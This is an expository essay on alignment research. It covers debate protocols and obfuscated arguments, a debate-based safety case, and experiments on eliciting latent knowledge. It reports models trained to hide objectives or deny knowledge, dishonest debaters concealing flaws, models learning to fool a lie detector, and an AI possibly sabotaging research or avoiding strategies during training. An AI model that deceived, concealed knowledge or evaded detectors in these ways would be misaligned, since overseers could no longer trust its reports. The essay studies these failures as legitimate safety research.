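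A theorem supports the proposal, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. If they play perfectly, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge makes only quick checks. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below a billion, and Bob thinks she is wrong. She gives a count for each half of the range, Bob points to the half with the error, and they repeat this on that half. After about thirty halvings, one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge doesn't have to check all billion numbers, provided that Bob always knows which half to choose.

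Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it identified the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but neither debater could lie about a pixel, and six pixels allow only a short argument.

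### The physics debates

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people played all the parts. The debaters argued about physics problems before judges who knew less physics. The first judges, hired online, were often inattentive, so the researchers screened new ones. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

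The dishonest debaters found many ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules each time. When the debaters steered away from their weak points, the researchers made both sides list separate claims and then selected one to pursue. When the debaters used vague words and settled on a meaning later, the researchers added cross-examination. With AI debaters, this means saving a copy of a debater when it makes a statement and later asking the copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't tailor its answer to the dispute. Nobody can copy a human debater, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

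Barnes and Christiano had no fix for the next trick, which they called an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater could offer a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither knew where. In their recipe for making one, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then asserts both the subclaim and that it implies the answer, and defends each assertion in the same way.

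In formal logic, a debater can defend a false claim F by choosing a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then asserting "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, but finding out which requires knowing whether A is true. Each further round doubles the number of claims without adding another false one, so ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

### One flaw in a thousand steps

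Suppose that Alice's argument has 1,000 steps. She splits her claim into ten subclaims, each of those into ten more, and each of those into ten steps that a person can check. Her conclusion is true only if every step is true. One step is false, but neither debater knows which, and it looks sound when checked alone unless the judge happens to ask the right question about it. Assume, in debate's favor, that the judge always asks the right question about whichever step the debate reaches.

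| Invented example | Honest argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| False steps | 0 | 1 |
| Chance that one randomly chosen step passes | 100% | 99.9% |
| Chance that 20 randomly chosen steps all pass | 100% | 98% |
| Steps to check for an even chance of finding a flaw | none to find | 500 |

An honest Bob facing a long, flawed argument can say only that there must be a flaw somewhere. A dishonest Bob can say the same about an honest argument, and the judge can hardly tell the difference. Trusting every long argument that survives a few checks rewards obfuscation, but distrusting them all punishes honest debaters whose arguments happen to be long. Small doubts about individual steps make the problem worse, because a judge who is 99.9 percent sure of each of 1,000 independent steps should be only 37 percent sure that all of them are right.

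The debate about primes avoided this problem only because Bob had the computing power to find the error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, we can essentially trust only arguments that the debaters could check in full or that stay correct despite a few mistakes.

It is less clear how often an AI could use the trick. The researchers could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, but Barnes later thought it plausible that the recipe would not work for every claim. She also thought the honest debaters might have done better by drawing on more independent lines of evidence. Under the worst-case standard, however, the builder still needed a new protocol.

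### Letting Bob be unsure

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for an honest debater with enormous computing power. But its debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. For a large piece of software, that would mean explaining how every part works before anyone had questioned it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to following one branch of the argument, but no longer required Bob to find the flaw. Alice is now the prover, who defends an answer, and Bob is the estimator, who says how likely each of her claims is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

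1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. If these imply a different probability for the original claim than Bob gave before, Alice gains when the difference is in the direction she named and loses when it is in the other.
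5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 until a person can judge the subclaim directly.
6. Alice says whether Bob's last estimate is too high or too low, and the human verdict decides how much she gains or loses.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if Bob's first estimate supports her answer. The stakes grow each round so that an honest Alice who catches Bob late in the debate more than makes up for her earlier losses.

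In the thousand-step example, Bob can tell that Alice's conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of zero. He says that exactly one of her ten subclaims is false and that he doesn't know which, which makes each 90 percent likely to be true. By the same reasoning, he gives 99 percent to each claim at the next level and 99.9 percent to each final step. If Alice bets that 99.9 percent is too low, she gains 0.001 when the step is sound and loses 0.999 when it is the false one. On average she gets

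0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

She could profit only if she knew something about the flaw's location that Bob didn't.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each debater. If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim, and makes an argument that meets a condition called stability, she earns at least a certain reward whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her average reward close to what her correct answers alone would earn. Together, these guarantees imply that if training reaches the right equilibrium, Alice answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly.

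Bob needs only modestly more computation than Alice if Alice uses few subclaims at a time. The limit on his size contains a factor of 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but its procedure for constructing him needs the true answers, so nobody could carry it out, and training would have to find him instead.

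### Stability

An argument is stable if small errors about its parts cause only small errors about the whole. More exactly, a split into subclaims is ρ-stable (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε,

probability that the main claim comes out wrong ≤ ρ × ε

This has to hold however the errors are related. Suppose a claim needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, and exactly one, chosen at random, is wrong. Each subclaim is wrong with probability 10 percent, but the claim is certain to fail, so ρ is 10. Now suppose a claim is true if most of 99 scientific papers support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of the 66, about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is just under 4. If only 50 papers supported it, a single mistake would overturn it and ρ would be 50.

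The value of ρ, which developers choose in advance, sets how quickly the stakes rise. Suppose they choose 4, and Alice honestly presents a sound argument of 1,000 steps. An honest Bob would lose 1/4⁴ to her, or about 0.004. But Bob can lie and give the same estimates as before, as though one step were false. His estimate for the final step is then wrong by only 0.001, so he loses 0.001, which is less than he would lose by being honest. If the developers choose 10, an honest Bob loses only 0.0001, so he does better to tell the truth. But the reward for an honest Alice is then so small that training may need on the order of 1,000 debates to detect it, which is no less work than checking every step.

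Without stability, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest one still can't expect to gain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. This failure is better than that of the human simulator, which gives a confident wrong answer. But the protocol would be of little use if most important questions had only unstable arguments.

The first version of the assumption limited the errors in each subclaim's probability given the earlier subclaims, which made the main theorem incorrect. Three researchers found the mistake, corrected the definition, and joined the paper as authors. The corrected version is dated July 2026. They could find the error because the assumption was part of a proof, which would not have been possible if the paper had said only that arguments should be "reasonably robust".

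Three months later, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gave a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice splits her claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob can win at once by showing that the split is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there. With the 66 papers, he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false one if Alice is lying. After three levels his chance is at least one in 64, although the full tree would have 970,299 claims at the bottom. Developers can raise the chance as high as they like by repeating the debate.

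This protocol works on every individual question, while the earlier guarantee held only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best policy whatever the other does, which should make training easier. And Bob no longer needs to produce convincing probabilities, so the factor of 2^(3*q*) disappears.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask people questions, without examining how they reach their answers. In the thousand-step example, any checker that is right at least 90 percent of the time needs at least 800 human judgements, even if it sees the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help. A protocol that avoids the need for stability would therefore have to use something about how human judgement works. Li and colleagues doubt that the best-known way of doing this in complexity theory could be adapted to people.

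### What a breaker can attack now

Another flaw that nobody can find no longer defeats the protocol, because Bob has an answer to it. A breaker has to attack the conditions of the theorem instead, and stability is an unusually clear one. The SmartVault repairs also turned out to need conditions, such as that a consistent false story takes more computation than translation, but nobody knew how to measure how much computation either takes. By contrast, anyone who has an argument's structure written out can calculate its ρ.

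The obvious attack is a question that an AI can answer but for which it has no stable argument. In a reply to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes thought such questions were easy to find, though perhaps rare. She cited Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without seeing any translated texts. The model may derive the right translation from countless patterns in the data without having a short argument that a person could follow. Barnes admired the theory but said that the protocol did not solve the examples in her original post, and that the title was a bit misleading. She had wanted to tell honest long arguments from obfuscated ones, and the protocol can reject both.

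Her objection is correct, and the later lower bound strengthens it. It applies most clearly to mathematical proofs, since one bad step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. That would handle proofs, but not a scientist's or a translator's trained intuition.

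Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that in the theory, both debaters have the same heuristics, and that Bob could not be expected to defend himself against a much stronger or very different model. He was surprised that the paper didn't say this more explicitly. The paper's mathematics included the assumption, since both debaters draw on the same set of functions, but nobody stated it in plain words until a reader described a failure.

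A third reader imagined judges who always find unpleasant claims improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could word them to exploit this bias, and Bob would lose whether he agreed with the judges or contradicted them. Irving called this a big issue. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, from October 2026, challenges the same premise. Its instructions to the debating models fix the facts and conclusion of each speech, and a separate plan controls the style used to connect them.

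Experiments so far have provided more evidence about judges' accuracy than about obfuscated arguments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several in which people or language models judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single AI that had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Irving thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so not finding any is only weak evidence that debate avoids them.

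### A safety case with its gaps marked

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, have built these results into an inventory. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The AI works in an offline data centre, sends out a paper after about 12 hours, and is then reset. The developer trains it by debate and keeps training it while it is in use. The argument that the AI is safe depends on four claims.

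| Claim | Support they propose | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the AI to play the debate game well | Further training brings little improvement | The AI may avoid trying good strategies so that training never reinforces them |
| An AI that plays well is mostly honest | A proof about the protocol, and tests of human judges | Stability, and judges' systematic errors |
| It stays about as honest in use | Training continues throughout | This works only where a few mistakes do little harm |
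| A few mistakes cannot cause a disaster | Analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Subtle sabotage over a long period |

A list of assumptions written in 2018 could have included good judges and successful training, since Irving and colleagues had already named both. It could hardly have included stability, which became an issue only after dishonest debaters had hidden flaws in long arguments about physics. Buhl and colleagues also attach "defeaters" to their evidence, meaning possible facts that would undermine it. One is that a debater might define the same word differently in different subclaims. Cross-examination was meant to stop this in 2020, but prover-estimator debate leaves it out. The inventory makes it easy to see that the newer protocol brings back a failure that an older one had fixed.

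The authors concede that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to alignment safety cases more generally, because they tend to justify a finished system, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. That criticism is fair for a safety case written just before deployment, but it applies less to this sketch, which describes a system nobody has built and which its authors use to choose research problems.

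The paper's evidence box for stability is blank. Filling it would require finding out how often useful research questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, a co-author, has proposed a test in which debaters can see a textbook's proof but the judge cannot. The judge has to decide whether the book uses one particular theorem to prove another. An honest debater would have to argue from a sense of what makes a proof natural, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

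## Experiments on trained models: do the failure stories happen?

Pfau's experiment would test an assumption that builders and breakers had argued about on paper. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thought they should test assumptions this way much more often. In the 2022 discussion under *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, he complained that the game leads researchers to assume one speculative danger after another, so that they explore "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and lose touch with the real problem.

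Turner's example is an AI that first learns by imitation and then earns rewards for approaching diamonds. A breaker can object that the AI might learn to pursue the reward itself, since that fits the training equally well. Turner conjectured that early in training, the AI has a concept of diamonds but no detailed model of its own training process. The first updates would then strengthen the concept of diamonds, and once acting on that concept earned the reward, later updates would do little to strengthen anything else. He granted that this argument might fail, but he thought people too often concluded that simple reinforcement learning could not work, when they should have asked "what parameter settings would make it be true or false" that the AI models the feedback process.

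Demski replied that the game allows for this. If the breaker uncovers a testable assumption, the builder's next move can be to "go test that thing". He suspected that Turner was describing a bias in which people treat a counterexample as final and never return to the original idea, even when the alternatives turn out no better. Turner agreed that he was criticising the game as he remembered experiencing it.

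They still disagreed about how much a test could show. Demski admitted to a bias against experiments, because he did not see how to generalise confidently from today's systems to highly capable ones. He compared this to checking only the near side of a hill to work out what the land looks like beyond it. His more specific reason was that a large enough network may contain, by chance, a subnetwork that already models the training process, even if smaller networks don't. Turner doubted this, and pointed out that the argument would count against every possible loss function, much as Shah's general failure story counts against every training method.

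Experiments can confirm a failure story more easily than they can dismiss one. A single trained model that fails in the predicted way shows that the story is possible, but researchers need many models to show that the failure is uncommon. If each training run had a 1 percent chance of producing a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, 300 independent runs would still have about a 5 percent chance of producing none. The results also cover only the kinds of training that researchers tried. Finding no failures would not make a strategy acceptable under the worst-case standard, but it would be useful to a developer choosing between strategies.

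### A consistency check on real models

The last of ARC's seven repairs penalised a reporter for inconsistent answers. A year after ARC's report, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used a much simpler kind of consistency to look for knowledge inside existing language models. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and they expected few other things that a model represents to have this property. Their method, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels from people:

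1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No".
2. Give both versions to the model and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the last word alone no longer separates them.
4. Train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, to give each version a probability of being true.

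If the probe gives the "Yes" version probability *p*⁺ and the "No" version *p*⁻, the loss for that question is

loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe that gives every statement a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. A probe that always assigned 1 to the true statement and 0 to the false one would have a loss of zero.

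Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2 percent of the time, and the models' own answers 67.2 percent. Probes trained on correct labels reached 83.7 percent. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe on its activations stayed at about 84 percent accurate. This looked like a small success at eliciting latent knowledge, since the probe was right in cases where the model's output was wrong.

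Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, including Shah, then acted as the breaker in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the text contains a certain word, let *h* be 1 if a question has it and 0 if not. A probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has zero loss. The first term is [*h* − *h*]² = 0, and the second is 0 because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0. A probe that detects an irrelevant word therefore has the same perfect loss as one that detects the truth. A second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows how to construct from any probe another with the same loss and any chosen answers.

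This is the same kind of tie as the one between ARC's two reporters, and it has the same limitation. Farquhar and colleagues note that their theorems don't show that training would find the bad probes, or even that a simple probe could express them. So they tested the probes on film reviews that the probes could already sort into positive and negative, adding "Banana" to the end of a random half and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy at sorting the reviews fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing, and in many runs the probe separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

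Real data rarely has such labels, so the researchers also used an opinion as the distraction. The prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random, and the probes learned to predict what Alice thought. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. In another version, the prompt described only Alice's general attitude, and almost half of the probes still learned her opinion on texts about companies. A probe that reports Alice's opinion resembles a simple human simulator. These experiments show that the failure is possible, but not how common it is, because the researchers chose the distractions.

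A list of assumptions written in 2022 would have included the premise that few features other than truth are consistent under negation, because Burns and colleagues stated it themselves. The counterexample pointed to a different assumption. Step 3 removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, so the method then depends on truth being the next most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) calls this an implicit assumption of the original method and tries to fix the problem by normalising groups of similar activations separately.

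Newer methods have the same weakness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm that searches for labels that fit together. When tested on a deliberately arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the algorithm did no better than guessing.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, measured how the damage depends on the distraction. They tested methods on choosing the correct solution to a maths problem from two options, and marked one of the two at random. When the mark was a character's agreement, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. With extra punctuation most lost less than five, and with a change of tense less than two. This is close to the sort of answer Turner wanted, since it shows when the failure is serious and when it hardly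 matters.

In a more realistic test, Canavan and colleagues used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. Nearly every method's answers about which statements were true matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts. They knew this only because they had the ratings. Someone using such a method on questions that nobody can check might not notice the failure until it caused a disaster.

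### Models with a known error

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make particular mistakes so that they could study the problem while knowing the right answers. The models answer correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and follow a wrong rule if it contains "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model given "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They made 96 such models from eight existing ones, using twelve sets of questions.

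The probes were trained only on prompts with Alice, then used on prompts with Bob. A probe could pass this training by learning either what is true or what the model is about to say, because the two differ only when Bob is in the prompt. On the prompts with Bob, probes that read the middle layers of the network mostly followed the truth, while those that read later layers were less predictable.

Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The best kind of probe recovered 89 percent of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's. When they trained the probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, the best recovered 75 percent of a gap that ran from 0.53 to 0.87, for a score of about 0.79. Contrast-consistent search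 recovered 54 percent in the same test, but only 15 percent when they trained it on all the examples without labels, as its inventors intended.

They also built an anomaly detector, an early version of the approach that ARC later gave lower priority. They fitted it to the activations from Alice's easy questions and used it to flag anything unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, although it was fitted without any examples of Bob.

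The probes mostly succeeded in generalizing from easy questions with honest answers to hard questions where the output is wrong, and the baseline strategy for the SmartVault depended on the same generalization. This is evidence that the failure is uncommon under these conditions, but the conditions are mild. Bob's rules are simple, the training that taught the models his wrong answers also taught them Alice's right ones, and nothing in it rewarded concealing the right answers. The 96 models also amount to fewer than 96 independent trials, because they come from only eight originals. Probes can do much worse in other settings. In later work on lie detection by EleutherAI, the research group behind several of the quirky models, all five linear probes gave reversed scores on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

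### Models trained to keep a secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing pressure by training three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they have it. One model, for instance, gave advice suited to a woman but said it didn't know the user's gender. A smaller AI then had to guess the secret. In two of the three families, it succeeded more than 90 percent of the time when it could have the model continue a text that someone else had begun. Methods that read the model's activations also helped, but less.

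The activation methods looked better in an earlier draft, for which Cywiński and colleagues had trained some of the models on almost nothing but the secret. That training left unusually clear traces of the secret in the models' activations. When they mixed in ten times as much ordinary conversation, the methods lost much of their advantage on one family of models. A builder who trusted the first result would have been misled by a side effect of how the test models were trained.

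In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective. Developers often train a language model with a second model that scores its answers as a person would. Marks and colleagues wrote fictional documents claiming that these scoring models have 52 strange preferences, such as a preference for chocolate in any recipe. They trained their model on the documents, then trained it further to exploit 47 of the preferences. It also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned to do whatever it believed the scoring models would prefer. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

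Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that could inspect the model and its training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only send it messages, did not. A few of the training documents stated the preferences outright, which gave the successful teams an advantage that real auditors might lack. On Turner's dispute with Demski, the experiment shows that a model can learn to pursue the approval of its own training process, but not that ordinary training would produce this result, because the researchers had to tell this model how the scoring worked.

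With a single model, it is hard to tell whether a result reflects the difficulty of the problem or the way the model was built. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Before any training in concealment, the models disclosed their behaviour in response to 9 percent or 51 percent of direct questions, depending on how they had learned it. After the more effective concealment training, the rate was 1 or 2 percent. An AI investigator that could only talk to the models identified the behaviour in about 37 percent of its attempts, with ten guesses per attempt. With the best tools, it succeeded in more than 50 percent.

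The models' training history also strongly affected these figures, so a success rate from one set of test models is a poor guide to the rate in another. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to withhold only the software flaws that a weaker overseer would miss. They argue that extracting answers from a model that reveals them easily is poor evidence about harder cases.

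*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models that withhold politically sensitive facts. No researcher arranged this behavior, which makes the models a more natural test, although here too somebody wanted the facts withheld.

### Does the model know better?

ARC required a breaker to show that the model knows its answer is wrong, but many experiments skip this step. A model trained to say that the sky is green may still represent the sky as blue, in which case it has hidden knowledge, or it may simply have learned something false.

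*Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, found that existing models trained to lie often fail this requirement because they don't believe the opposite of what they say. If a lie detector misses such a model's false statements, the detector may be bad or the model may not have been lying. If it catches them, it may be responding to something else about the training. Either way, the experiment neither confirms the failure story nor makes it less likely. Cooney and colleagues built 13 new models and checked each model's written reasoning to confirm that it believed the opposite of what it said.

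The same doubt applies to probes. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compares probes with a crude method that uses ten features of the visible answer. In the usual setting, where a model writes out its answer, the crude method did as well or better. A probe's success in that setting is no evidence that the model contains information missing from its answer, because the information was already in the text.

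The study also includes a task designed to remove such clues. An ant moves around a grid, and the model has to judge a claim about where it ends up, which can't be done from the claim alone. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output 0.59, so the activations held some knowledge that the output did not reveal. On paths too long for the model to follow silently, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54, close to guessing. The model has some hidden knowledge in this task, but less than a careless comparison would suggest.

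### A reporter trained on answers that people can check

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) comes closest to building ARC's reporter. The researchers gave an open model with 27 billion parameters a second role, the observer, which shares the model's internal computation and answers questions about what the assistant is doing. They trained the observer on questions with known answers. In some, it had to predict how the assistant would respond to a prompt, and the researchers got the answer by running the assistant. In others, it had to infer the assistant's hidden instruction from a response.

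They then tested it on kinds of misconduct that were not in its training, such as falsely claiming to have run code or changing an ethical judgement to please the user.

| Who answers the question about the assistant | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The observer | 0.907 |
| The assistant, after the same training without a separate role | 0.877 |
| The assistant, after general training in honesty | 0.864 |
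| A more capable outside model that reads the conversation | 0.828 |
| A decoder that translates the assistant's activations into words | 0.796 |
| The assistant, with no extra training | 0.776 |

A reporter that only simulated an outside reader should do no better than a good outside reader. The observer's lead over the more capable outside model therefore suggests that the observer uses some of what the assistant computes internally. Two larger models trained on the observer's data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the paper takes as further evidence that access to the assistant's internals matters. But both scored well below the outside model that had no such training, so the data may have suited them badly.

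This result is encouraging for the builder, but it comes from one model, and the test for cheating on coding tasks had only 40 cases. More importantly, every question was about the assistant's own conduct, which researchers can check by running it again or by looking at what it did. The observer generalised from one set of checkable questions to another, but the breaker's story is about questions nobody can check, such as whether a diamond is still there behind a hacked camera.

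*Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that models that learned to admit simple factual errors also became more willing to admit to a hidden objective. But the objectives were instructions in the prompt, and the authors warn that models might behave differently if they acquired an objective through training.

### Which conditions produce dishonesty

Models can lie without being trained to. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that most leading models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure, and that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Turner's question about which settings determine whether this happens is harder to answer.

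Two studies tested whether the failure stories happen under particular kinds of training. In *Avoiding AI Deception*, researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, added a lie detector to the training process to see whether models would become honest or learn to evade it. Some runs produced honest models, as a builder might have predicted, and others produced models that fooled the detector, as a breaker might have predicted. The outcome depended partly on how strongly training held the model to its original, honest behaviour. With a detector that caught about two-thirds of lies, tightening this hold reduced the rate of deception from as much as 95 percent to as little as 25 percent.

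*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives a way to predict, before training, whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it cannot support, and a training schedule that avoids this. The prediction method is more useful than a list of past failures because developers can apply it to rewards they haven't tried. The evidence so far comes from small models doing an artificial task, coding, and school mathematics. According to the paper, nobody has tested whether the threshold holds at larger scale.

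Demski's hill is still in the way, and some evidence suggests that the problems beyond it are worse. *Seamless Deception* (2026) reports that larger models are better at concealing knowledge, so a detector that works on a small model may fail on a larger one. But researchers can measure this trend across existing model sizes. If a method weakens steadily as models grow, its builder has good reason to expect problems with the next model before anyone trains it.

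## Cryptography: what years of failed attacks show

Alignment researchers can't yet experiment on the systems they worry about most, so a builder may have little more than an argument and the fact that nobody has broken it. Cryptographers have long relied on this kind of evidence. In *My research methodology*, Christiano says cryptographers also began with stories about how somebody might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at formal definitions of security. He hoped alignment might follow a similar path, although he expected it to end in convincing arguments and years of failed attacks rather than a proof.

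Wei Dai, who had cited practical systems that failed despite their security proofs, asked why the comparison didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic, as it had made Dai. Christiano wasn't sure, and said he might become more pessimistic if he worked through cases where people's analyses had gone wrong in subtle and surprising ways. But he strongly expected that theorists had described attacks on the systems Dai cited before anyone built them, at least if anyone had examined those systems formally. In his experience, holes in a security model are easy to find, and they persist because people don't care enough about security to fix them.

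He suggested SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, as a test. He guessed that somebody already knew of a serious weakness that its security proof did not cover. If nobody did, he thought an interested layperson could probably find one with moderate effort. He also doubted that alignment was like cryptography, because alignment seems to be more about not creating an adversary in the first place.

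Christiano's answer is reasonable for proofs that leave out part of the real system. But it doesn't cover attacks that experts looked for and missed, or a widely trusted premise that turns out to be false, both of which happened in 2026.

### Proofs and survival

Cryptographers have two kinds of reason to trust a scheme. The first is a conditional proof, which shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that seems hard. The second is a record of failed attacks. The designers publish the scheme, other people try to break it, and confidence grows as the attacks fail.

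The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that researchers lack the tools to prove strong limits on how fast problems can be solved, so they assume that certain problems are hard. They believe these assumptions largely because many people have tried to solve the problems quickly and failed. A proof that relies on such an assumption is therefore like a list of assumptions with one main entry, and the evidence for that entry is a failed search for counterexamples.

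### HAWK

A digital signature lets a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. HAWK is a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Its designers entered it in a US government selection process that opened in 2022, and it survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an attack on it in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*.

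HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could be found efficiently, but they had not established whether it could. Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, found a symmetry that worked. The attack roughly halves the scheme's effective key length. For the smallest version, it reduces the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but it would also reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction.

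The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The one researcher involved knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked together, and one rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it.

In Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green was most concerned that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It extended well-known tools and applied them more thoroughly, so two years of review had missed something the reviewers could have found with their own methods. Green thinks too few people have studied the hard problems behind this kind of cryptography, even the older ones, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

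The model had less success against AES, the most widely used cipher of its type and a standard since 2001. It made the best attacks on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling 200 to 800 times faster. But the improved attack still requires 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which is impossible in practice, and the full cipher is unaffected. This is what one would expect if heavier scrutiny leaves fewer weaknesses to find, although Green also points out that designers deliberately make such ciphers messy and hard to untangle.

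### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The second failure came from complexity theory. In the problem called 3-SAT, each condition names three true-or-false variables and is met if at least one of them has the right value. The question is whether any assignment of values meets every condition. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ assignments to try. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that for some fixed *c* greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs

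2^(*c* × *n*) steps

in the worst case. A better algorithm might reduce the exponent, but only down to some fixed fraction of *n*.

In October 2026, an OpenAI model disproved this. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the exponent in the new algorithm is proportional to

*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)

The part after *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring constant factors, it is 0.75 when *n* is 2⁶⁴ and 0.5 when *n* is 2²⁵⁶. Anthropic published a separate refutation, found by one of its models, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). People posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook described another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

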